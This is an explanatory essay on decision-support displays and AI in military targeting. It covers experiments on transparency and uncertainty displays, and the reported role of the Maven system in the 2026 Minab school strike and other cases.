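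The researchers therefore built their display to plot an aircraft's altitude and range over time, together with the reach of its weapons and the ship's. Another part shows which planned responses are due and which the crew has already carried out. The list of evidence for and against the current assessment also shows what is unknown and what the crew must assume to accept the assessment. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, the crew may have to assume that it is armed, and seeing this assumption written down may prompt them to send a friendly aircraft to look. The version Morrison and colleagues describe also has an arrow showing whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, much like the indicator Matt Jaffe had wanted for Aegis.

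They tested a slightly earlier version with eight expert teams, each centred on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Each team went through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous tracks, two with only the usual displays and two with the new display added, for a total of 32 runs.

With the new display, the teams identified significantly more of the tracks that independent experts considered critical, both early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious. The teams were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They issued about as many warnings as before, but several of the experts considered the number of warnings a poor measure, because a commander who understands the situation may have good reason not to provoke anyone.

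The teams also talked less about raw sensor data, since more of it was on the screen. Questions about speed, altitude and IFF made up a smaller share of their requests for clarification, and questions about ambiguous orders a somewhat larger one, though the increase was not significant. The researchers noticed that officers using the display were more precise about which track they meant, and think this encouraged others to ask when an order was unclear. That would be useful on a ship where people confuse track numbers.

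This is good evidence that a better display can help real officers at their own job, even after little practice with it. It is weaker evidence that showing reasons helps, because the researchers couldn't test the parts of the display separately. The officers looked most often at the track summary, the altitude plot and the planned responses. They rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. However, the test measured how early they recognised critical tracks and whether they defended the ship in time, not whether they shot at fewer airliners.

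The officers disliked one part, which used coloured squares to show how well a track's readings matched those of a known threat. They didn't use the squares as intended, and the designers dropped them from the next version. Earlier analysis had found that 87% of the information exchanged when officers assessed a situation involved this kind of matching, so knowing how experts think is apparently not enough to predict which display they will find useful.

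### Showing uncertainty to air-defence experts

The TADMUS display mostly organised data that crews already had. A Swedish experiment tested the effect of also showing how good the data are. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), 22 experienced air traffic operators identified and prioritised objects in an air-defence scenario, with a few minutes for each decision. Only one of the two groups had a display that showed the accuracy of sensor values by line thickness, drew a translucent circle around each uncertain position, and scored the quality of each track from 0 to 1.

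The group that saw the uncertainty needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification, took no longer, and reported no higher workload. But they also assigned higher priorities and labelled more objects hostile or suspect. Neither their accuracy nor their confidence in their decisions differed significantly from the other group's. The paper suggests that when safety is at stake, experts who see uncertainty imagine the worst case.

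The experiment was too small to show that accuracy stayed the same. With 22 people in equal groups, it would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations. The shift towards hostile labels is therefore better established than the lack of an effect on accuracy. The shift also fits the finding that American soldiers in virtual reality became less cautious about calling distant figures enemies when they saw a threat estimate.

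Extra suspicion does little harm if it only leads to a closer look or a radio call. But if the crew can fire on an aircraft once it is labeled hostile, a display designed to make people careful could lead to more attacks on friendly aircraft.

A review by DST Group found that animated displays of uncertainty generally supported decisions less well than static ones. In one target-identification task, people did worse when a symbol showing the degree of uncertainty came with a written note on confidence than when it appeared alone. The reviewers thought the extra text might have overloaded the participants.

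### Fighter pilots and the cost in time

In another Swedish test, which Helldin and colleagues published in 2014, fighter pilots classified targets using three displays. The first gave only text about the object, the second added the software's suggested class, and the third also graphed the sensor values behind the suggestion, including uncertain past values. Pilots classified the most targets correctly and trusted the system most with the third display. They took longer with either display that contained a suggestion than with text alone, and reported slightly higher workload when they saw the sensor values.

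*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) notes that the last display held far more information than the others, so pilots may have done better with it because they had more facts about the target, whether or not they understood the software better. The pilots expected to become faster with training. Helldin's thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, reports the same mixture of benefits and possible drawbacks across several domains. It adds that designers seldom put information about a system's limits on its main display.

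A few extra seconds can be worthwhile if they prevent a wrong classification, but a crew may not have them. How much the delay matters also depends on what the pilots were doing during it. Training and a simpler layout could shorten the delay if they were reading new data. But if they were comparing the suggestion with their own judgement, shortening it would remove the check that makes a human operator useful.

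### When the advice is wrong

Reasons might persuade people to accept advice even when it is wrong. Chan's own experiment bears on this objection. Twenty-seven staff at DST Group, most with little or no experience of the task, identified ships on a simulated radar display as friendly, neutral or suspect. A software agent recommended an identity based on data from an unmanned aircraft. Each participant used three versions of the display. One showed the agent's basic assessment, another added its reasons, and a third added its projections as well.

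The agent was right about 70% of the ships. It was wrong about the rest because it lacked information from the ship's own radar and from the signals that vessels automatically broadcast about themselves. Participants could see both on the same screen, so they had the information to catch every mistake.

| | Basic assessment | With reasons | With reasons and projections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
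| Accepted correct advice | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Rejected wrong advice and chose the right identity | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Time to accept correct advice | 25 s | 24 s | 27 s |
| Time to reject wrong advice correctly | 26 s | 33 s | 33 s |

Across all ships, participants' accuracy rose from about 84% to 93%. All of the improvement came from accepting correct advice more often. The differences in the second row were not significant, and each participant saw only six wrong recommendations per display, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate change in either direction.

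Participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, with their sensitivity rising from 1.99 to 2.66. They also became more inclined to agree with the agent. The two changes seem to have cancelled out for wrong advice. If participants had only been persuaded to agree more often, they would have accepted more of the wrong advice as well as the right.

Chan suggests that people want a stronger argument before they reject advice that comes with reasons. Another, simpler explanation is that the agent's reasons were sensible given its incomplete data. A list of reasons shows the information the software used, so nothing on it will look wrong if the problem is information the software never received. A crew could read every reason behind a "hostile" label and find them all true, while the one fact that would show the aircraft is not hostile is on another display.

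The TADMUS list of evidence partly answers this objection, because it includes contrary evidence, missing information and assumptions. In Chan's task, a line such as "ship's own radar data not considered" would have shown participants where to look. Neither experiment tested such a line separately, so it is not known whether it would have improved their rejections.

These figures only partly support the objection about time. Reasons did not significantly slow participants down when the advice was right, but participants took about seven seconds longer to reject wrong advice. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers nearly two kilometres in that time. Even the fastest correct decisions in the table took 24 seconds on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about a crew with only ten seconds to decide. Such a crew would have to learn the system's typical reasons in training and look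 only for unusual ones.

### Unmanned vehicles and confidence ratings

The most common task in this research is managing unmanned vehicles. In an influential experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which Bhaskara reviews, participants chose between two plans for sending vehicles on a mission, one of which the software recommended. They accepted correct recommendations 76% of the time when they saw only the plan, 87% when they also saw the software's reasoning, and 89% when they saw its uncertainty too. The last two figures did not differ reliably. Trust in the software rose only when the display included the uncertainty. Showing uncertainty may therefore increase trust in a system without helping people use it better.

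The 2024 experiment tested, with a similar task, whether reasons and confidence ratings work better together. In it, 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. They had up to 25 seconds per mission and learned afterwards whether the advice had been right. In half the missions, the display showed only how the software weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed how the software had scored each vehicle on these factors and which effects of weather and terrain it had included. On every mission, about half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which they knew meant 60% and 90%.

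The fuller display helped on nearly every measure. Students accepted more of the correct advice, an increase that was large by the usual standards. They also made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload and more trust. But once again, they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more biased towards agreeing.

This is harder to excuse than Chan's result, because here the errors were visible in the explanation. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, and a student could have noticed by comparing the graph with the map. An explanation helps people catch errors only if they check it, and perhaps the students instead took the graph's presence as a sign that the software had done its work.

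The confidence ratings had no overall effect on any outcome, although the students paid attention to them. When the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, and they took longer. The fuller display did not change this pattern. The researchers had hoped that a low rating would prompt people to examine the reasons more closely, but found no sign that it did.

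Part of the explanation may be that confidence ratings could help only a little in this experiment. The signal detection model from the reliability experiments can show how much such a rating helps. The example again uses an invented person whose own sensitivity is 1.5 and for whom both kinds of error are equally bad, and it assumes that low and high ratings are equally common.

| How often low- and high-confidence advice is right | Best accuracy knowing only the average | Best accuracy using the ratings |
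| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% and 90% | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| 25% and 89% | 77.7% | 86.5% |

The top row matches the 2024 experiment, where even perfect use of the ratings would have added only about two percentage points. The bottom row uses the figures from McGuirl and Sarter's test with pilots in icy conditions, where confidence information did help. Low-confidence advice was wrong three times out of four, so pilots gained by rejecting it. Some of them reported rejecting it every time, which means they would also have rejected it when it was right.

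The small gain in the top row is still worth having. Nearly all of it would come from catching more wrong advice, about 59% instead of 51%. The fuller display failed to help the students catch more wrong advice, and they got no measurable part of this gain. A confidence rating is therefore most useful when it separates very good advice from very bad, and when operators have practised what to do with each rating. An officer can't tell from "somewhat confident" alone whether to check, wait or look at another sensor.

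### Where the studies agree

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed this research for safety-critical work. According to the paper on the 2024 experiment, their review and two others indicate that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without requiring more time or effort. These findings don't overturn the results for the Swedish pilots, whose task and displays were different.

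The benefit also appears outside laboratory studies of students. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on automated collision avoidance at sea, tested layers of information about the system's reasoning with 34 navigators. The layers affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance, but not their mental workload. Studies with experts in nuclear control rooms and with soldiers have mostly found similar results, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

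The studies agree most that showing a system's reasons helps people accept correct advice. The evidence is much less consistent on whether it helps them reject wrong advice. Chan cites earlier studies, including one by Mercado and colleagues, in which transparency did help people reject wrong advice, but it did not help Chan's own participants or the students in the 2024 study do so. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with a more transparent system rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. For air defence, the most important question is whether transparency helps crews reject wrong advice, because a crew that accepts all advice has no use for explanations.

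Showing more information can also make results worse. In Bhaskara's review of five early studies, the most transparent display often wasn't the best. In a study by Wright and colleagues, software helped participants route a convoy and gave its reason for suggesting a route change, such as fog ahead. Performance fell when the display also showed when the software had received that information. The extra detail seemed to make participants unsure what to conclude.

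This result casts doubt on showing operators the age of every piece of data, as Doroftei and colleagues recommend for counter-drone systems. The age of a report is relevant, since fog may have lifted after the report was made. But a label such as "one hour old" leaves the operator to decide whether an hour is too long. Doroftei and colleagues' fading symbols might work better, provided the crew has learned beforehand when to treat data as out of date.

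Showing uncertainty has given the least consistent results. In a study by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants understood the situation better when they saw the software's reasons and predictions, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed how uncertain these were. In another study, people rated a display as less usable when it included uncertainty. Together with the hostile labels in the Swedish experiment, these results suggest that a display of uncertainty should be tested on the actual task before a crew uses it.

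Differences in workload may explain some of the disagreement. Chan describes a study in which information about the context of an automated recommendation improved performance only when the workload was high. With a light workload, people may have time to work things out for themselves. But operators also have the least time to read when the workload is high, so the information must be very quick to take in.

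### Explanations of learned models

All these findings depend on the display showing the system's actual reasons. In the 2024 experiment it did, because the researchers designed the graph to match the software's calculation, including its mistakes. A threat-evaluation system built on rules or weighted scores can also show its actual reasons. If altitude adds 0.2 to a rating, the display can report that figure.

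A learned classifier provides no such figure, because few of its many weights mean anything to a person. Designers therefore often add a second program that estimates which inputs mattered or imitates the classifier with simpler rules. The officer then reads the second program's explanation, which can be wrong even when the classifier's label is right.

Suppose a classifier has learned from recordings of exercises in which the "enemy" always attacked from the north, flying fast and low. It may have learned to label aircraft from the north as hostile. An explanation program that uses only speed and altitude would find that they predict the label very well, and would display "fast and low" as the reason. When a friendly jet returns from the north, fast and low, the classifier labels it hostile. The display gives a reason that an officer would find convincing, but doesn't show that the label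 was based on direction.

Designers would have to measure how well the explanations match the classifier separately for the tracks it mislabels, because an overall figure could be high even if the explanations were wrong on all of them. If the classifier mislabels 100 of 10,000 tracks, an explanation program that describes it correctly on the other 9,900 and wrongly on those 100 is 99% faithful, but it is wrong in every case where the officer most needs it. The mislabeled tracks are likely to be the unusual ones that a simpler set of rules handles worst.

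Engineers can test an explanation by changing the inputs. In the example, they could move the same simulated aircraft to the south while keeping its speed and altitude. If the label changes to friendly, the displayed reason left out something important. They could also slow the aircraft down, and if the label stays hostile, speed was not the reason. These tests take time and a good simulator, so crews cannot run them during an engagement. They belong in development and in checks before deployment.

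Explanations in fluent sentences need particular care because they sound equally plausible whether or not they reflect how the system reached its output. They may also discourage checking, as the conversational assistant for detecting attacks on drones seemed to do.

Explanations of learned models can still help operators if they are usually faithful, for example by letting an officer notice that a label is based on a missing IFF reply. But the officer should treat an explanation as fallible, like the system's other outputs, and the makers should state how they tested it. The favourable results for reasons in simpler systems may not apply to learned models.

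Some of the most useful information on a display doesn't depend on the software's reasoning. An arrow showing that an aircraft is climbing comes from the radar, so it is just as informative when the classifier is wrong. The TADMUS designers chose to organise data for officers and leave most of the judgement to them. With a learned classifier, showing the measurements next to the label lets the officer check the label against them, provided that the measurements are sound and there is time to look.

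## AI-assisted targeting systems in use

Armed forces already use machine-learning models in operations, but mostly to choose targets to attack rather than to judge incoming threats. An air-defence officer has seconds or minutes to decide about an object that may be about to kill the crew, so waiting is dangerous. A planner can usually leave a building off the target list until somebody has checked it, because the building will not move. Planners often have to hurry because of the pace their commanders chose.

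Some lessons from air defence don't apply to planners working from a list of fixed sites, who have no IFF replies to interpret and rarely need to act within ten seconds. But planners depend on stored data even more than crews depend on radar. A radar measures an aircraft's position again every few seconds, whereas the record of a building can stay wrong for years. Planners also need to know the age and source of their data. Several people reading the same record don't provide independent confirmation, just as several displays of one track don't.

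### What Maven does

The best-documented of these systems grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for using AI in targeting. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes the programme's two main parts: algorithms that detect objects in drone and satellite images, and a single tool that combines data from many sources. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests. Palantir, a data-analytics company, took over and supplies the tool, called the Maven Smart System.

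The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans, according to Military Times. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system also identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, which takes minutes instead of hours or days.

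Accounts differ on how much the AI contributes. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, a large language model built into Maven, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents. A ranking could mislead an officer through the way it weights different factors, as a list of threat values could, and a summary could do so by leaving out an important document.

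It is also unclear how many targets Maven finds itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Albergotti's sources say the AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites come from lists U.S. Central Command has compiled over decades. Both accounts could be right if Maven's suggestions included sites already on those lists.

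Little is publicly known about Maven's accuracy. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The figures predate the Iran war, and the system may have improved since. They also don't separate false alarms from misses, and they cover only recognising objects in images, which is one part of deciding what to attack. Software could correctly recognise a building in every image without detecting that it is now used as a school.

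A different, experimental U.S. Air Force targeting AI did worse in 2021. Military Times reports that it was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its own confidence estimate was 90%.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, while classes were in session. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a count by the investigative outlet Drop Site News of at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. At the time, American forces were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard less than 100 yards from the school.

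The school building had once been part of the base. The dates in this table come from satellite images and press reports on the targeting process, including The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

| Date | Evidence about the site |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | The school building and the base are in one compound |
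| By early 2016 | A barrier separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2017 | Google Earth shows an outdoor play area |
| 2019 | An intelligence analyst notes that the site has changed |
| December 2025 | Images show dozens of people in the schoolyard, apparently playing |
| 28 February 2026 | The missile strike |

According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst's note had no effect because the analyst recorded the changes in a tool that was not linked to MIDB, the official target database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the official record. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and GAO, the congressional auditor that had examined the Dhahran failure, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

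Central Command then produced the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to early findings reported in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The barrier, the separate entrance and the play area were already there by then, so the age of the images can't fully explain the mistake. Perhaps nobody compared them with older images, or nobody was looking for signs of a school.

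### How the target passed its reviews

The proposed target went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by The New Indian Express and based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers would also have rechecked each target in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare satellite images for changes. It isn't known whether anyone requested that comparison for this site.

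Two other checks might have helped. U.S. doctrine includes optional target vetting, which examines the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Central Command also had a team responsible for reducing civilian harm, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources say nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

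Many reviewers give little protection if they all start from the same record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and that each of five reviewers would notice half of them by checking against other evidence. If the reviewers check independently, all five miss only one outdated record in 32, so on average fewer than one of the 20 targets stays on the list. If all five only confirm that the target matches the official record, all 20 stay.

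The pace made separate checks harder. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources say that planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 in a matter of days after diplomatic talks collapsed. If they had worked around the clock for four days, a single team would have had less than six minutes for each target, and ten teams dividing the targets would have had almost an hour. Neither the real number of teams nor the average time per target is public.

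But even a few minutes might have been enough for someone assigned to look outside the military's own records. The school had a website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The checkers' instructions may therefore have mattered as much as the time they had.

### Warnings about old data

In July 2026, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting software had carried warnings that some records were years out of date and needed checking. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings, including the one that hit the school. Two of them said the reason was "expediency". Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of the report, adds that a senior officer had to approve a site with such a warning before it could go on the strike list.

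The warnings may have been too common to stand out. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that CNN found much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. An officer who sees the same warning on a large share of the targets can't investigate every case, and may start to treat approval as a formality.

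The warning was also vague. It showed commanders that a record was old, but most old records of military bases are probably still correct. The analyst's note was more useful because it recorded that this particular site had changed, but it was in another system. A warning such as "no image checked since 2019; a wall now divides this site" would have been much harder to dismiss. The Army's warning before the Dhahran attack was similarly vague.

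CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's, in which confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage. Both could be true if the people who saw the warning were not the people who were confident, or if those who saw it assumed that a base was unlikely to have changed. Better displays might help prevent another such strike if reviewers never knew that the record was doubtful, but if commanders knew and went ahead, a better display would have done little without a rule that made them check.

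### Bad intelligence or too much speed

Albergotti argues that people, not AI, were to blame, because analysts either failed to recognise the changes in the images or failed to put what they knew into the database. Software that compared images or searched the internet might have caught the error, so on this view more AI would have made the strike less likely. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, had no inside knowledge but told Military Times that the incident looked like a strike on given coordinates rather than an AI malfunction.

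The opposing argument is that Maven's speed weakened the checking of targets, even if Maven itself made no errors. It let a limited staff prepare far more strikes than they could have by hand, but it didn't help them find out any faster what a building was used for. A smaller first-day list might have left out a low-priority fixed site, or left time to examine it.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, supports parts of both arguments. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also told Albergotti that "there will be a risk of becoming overly reliant on machine outputs". He said that the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it.

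Bloomberg reported that some military personnel expected Maven to identify inconsistent or outdated intelligence behind a target. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data or for finding deficiencies in them, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, the software worked as designed, but some users relied on it for a check it didn't make.

That trust would be misplaced in Lee and See's sense, because it would rest on a mistake about the system's purpose. Those users needed to know that Maven would pass on an old record without checking whether it was still true, not how a language model or a ranking algorithm works. However, this evidence is third-hand, and it isn't known whether anyone who reviewed the Minab site held that belief.

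The evidence is stronger for a failure of human intelligence work than for an effect of speed. Several news organisations independently describe the outdated record and the unlinked note, and those faults would have existed without Maven. An effect of speed is plausible, but nobody has published how long reviewers spent on this target or how long they would have spent without the software. Still, blaming human error alone would be too simple, because commanders knew, or could have known, that many records were old, and they adopted a pace that left little chance of updating them.

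Palantir has since developed functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it, according to Bloomberg. Some targeting experts also want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. Such checks would probably have identified the school. But reviewers may check less themselves once the software does it for them, so they would need to know which sources it searches and how often it misses something. The software would still miss a small clinic or a home that is on no map.

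### The unpublished investigation

The United States at first denied striking the area, and President Trump suggested without evidence that Iran had done it. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the U.S. at fault and that the military had begun a formal investigation, including interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike. A U.S. official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

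The full report on the Iran school strike is still unpublished. Bloomberg reported that investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and an over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, and it does not appear to have released the report in the days after the vote.

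A defence policy bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The requirement would have no effect as long as the Pentagon says the work isn't finished. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release.

The reported phrase "over-reliance on artificial intelligence" could mean that reviewers accepted Maven's output without checking it, assumed that Maven had already checked the data, or took on too many targets because Maven made planning fast. Training might correct the first two failures, but only commanders could correct the third. Until the report comes out, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell which the investigators meant or how much evidence they had.

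### Early use in Syria and Somalia

Maven was in use long before the Iran war. Shabibi's article for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, describes a 2019 case in Syria, drawing on a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

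If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but this provided almost no information about the intent of the people in it. During a dangerous raid, a commander could easily take a military system's alert as a sign that an object is a threat, even if the system only detects that the object is there.

Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after U.S. forces began using Maven's algorithms there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the algorithms reduced it. The Intercept co-published the article as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

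The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted. Outsiders therefore cannot compare strikes made with and without it, only the periods before and after the military began using it. Anything else that changed at about the same time could also explain a difference between those periods.

At least two other things changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, American forces could then kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group Al Shabab, whereas for most of Barack Obama's presidency the person had to be a threat to the United States. The new rules also required less coordination between military and intelligence agencies before a strike.

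The number of strikes also rose, from 48 in Obama's eight years (6 a year) to 219 in Trump's first four (about 55 a year), according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*. With that increase, total civilian harm would more than quadruple even if harm per strike fell by half. A fair test of Maven would need to measure harm per strike and account for the looser rules.

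The data are uncertain. According to an article on Hiiraan Online, Airwars' records are a valuable foundation for examining possible civilian harm, but people who use them without careful caveats can reach wrong conclusions about how the campaign changed over time. This risk applies to a comparison of the campaign before and after December 2017.

The analysis therefore supports its cautious conclusion better than its headline. Anyone who claims Maven made American strikes in Somalia safer should have to produce evidence, and the public record apparently contains none. But that doesn't mean Maven caused the additional harm. The Pentagon could help settle the question by publishing which strikes used the software.

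### Reports from Gaza

In 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, citing anonymous intelligence officers, that an Israeli target-recommendation system called Lavender had marked suspected militants in Gaza and that officers often spent only seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

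In both accounts a person approves the target, so the dispute is largely about how that person checks it. A rule requiring an independent examination doesn't show that one took place. Records would be better evidence if they showed how long analysts spent on each target, which other sources they opened and how often they rejected a recommendation.

### Three jets over Kuwait

AI can be blamed for an accident before the cause is known. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15 fighters, whose pilots ejected and survived. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the losses to the risks of AI in weapons. It described a Kuwaiti Patriot battery as the likely source of the fire and raised the question of why the Patriot's software would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile, but acknowledged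 that the cause might never become public.

By then, the Wall Street Journal had instead reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter misidentified the jets and fired three missiles at them after they appeared on local radar, according to a summary by Israel National News. If so, the Patriot's software didn't cause the shootdown, and there is no public evidence that AI played a part. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* later also described the incident as Kuwaiti friendly fire.

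The shootdowns of 2003 made the Patriot theory reasonable, but they couldn't show what had happened this time. The early report about the F/A-18 doesn't fully explain the incident either. The pilot may have misidentified the jets without outside input, or acted on a wrong label from a radar operator or a support system. An inquiry would need to establish what information the pilot had, including whether the F-15s answered IFF queries.

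### What U.S. rules require of operators

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version required weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required controls that trained operators could readily understand and that gave them transparent feedback on the system's status. The Pentagon may have changed these requirements since.

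The 2023 requirements would have been relevant to a Patriot crew that didn't know which mode its launchers were in. They apply less clearly to Maven, because the directive covers weapon systems and Maven is planning software. A missile that flies to coordinates chosen by people can satisfy the directive even if those people don't know how old the record is that the coordinates came from.

Rules on targeting only partly cover this gap. Commanders must distinguish military from civilian objects, and Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. But this duty doesn't specify what a planner must know about the software. Target vetting would have examined the intelligence itself, but it is optional, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable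 for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign.

The Pentagon is expanding its use of Maven. Military Times reports that in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, with adoption across all military branches due by September. Also in March, witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

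Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, said after the Minab strike that a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". Commanders therefore need to know what their staff and software have checked. A useful rule might require that the person approving a target see the date of the latest image, any unresolved warnings, and the name of the person who last confirmed from a separate source what the site is used for. If nobody had confirmed this, the commander would have to decide openly whether the strike could wait.
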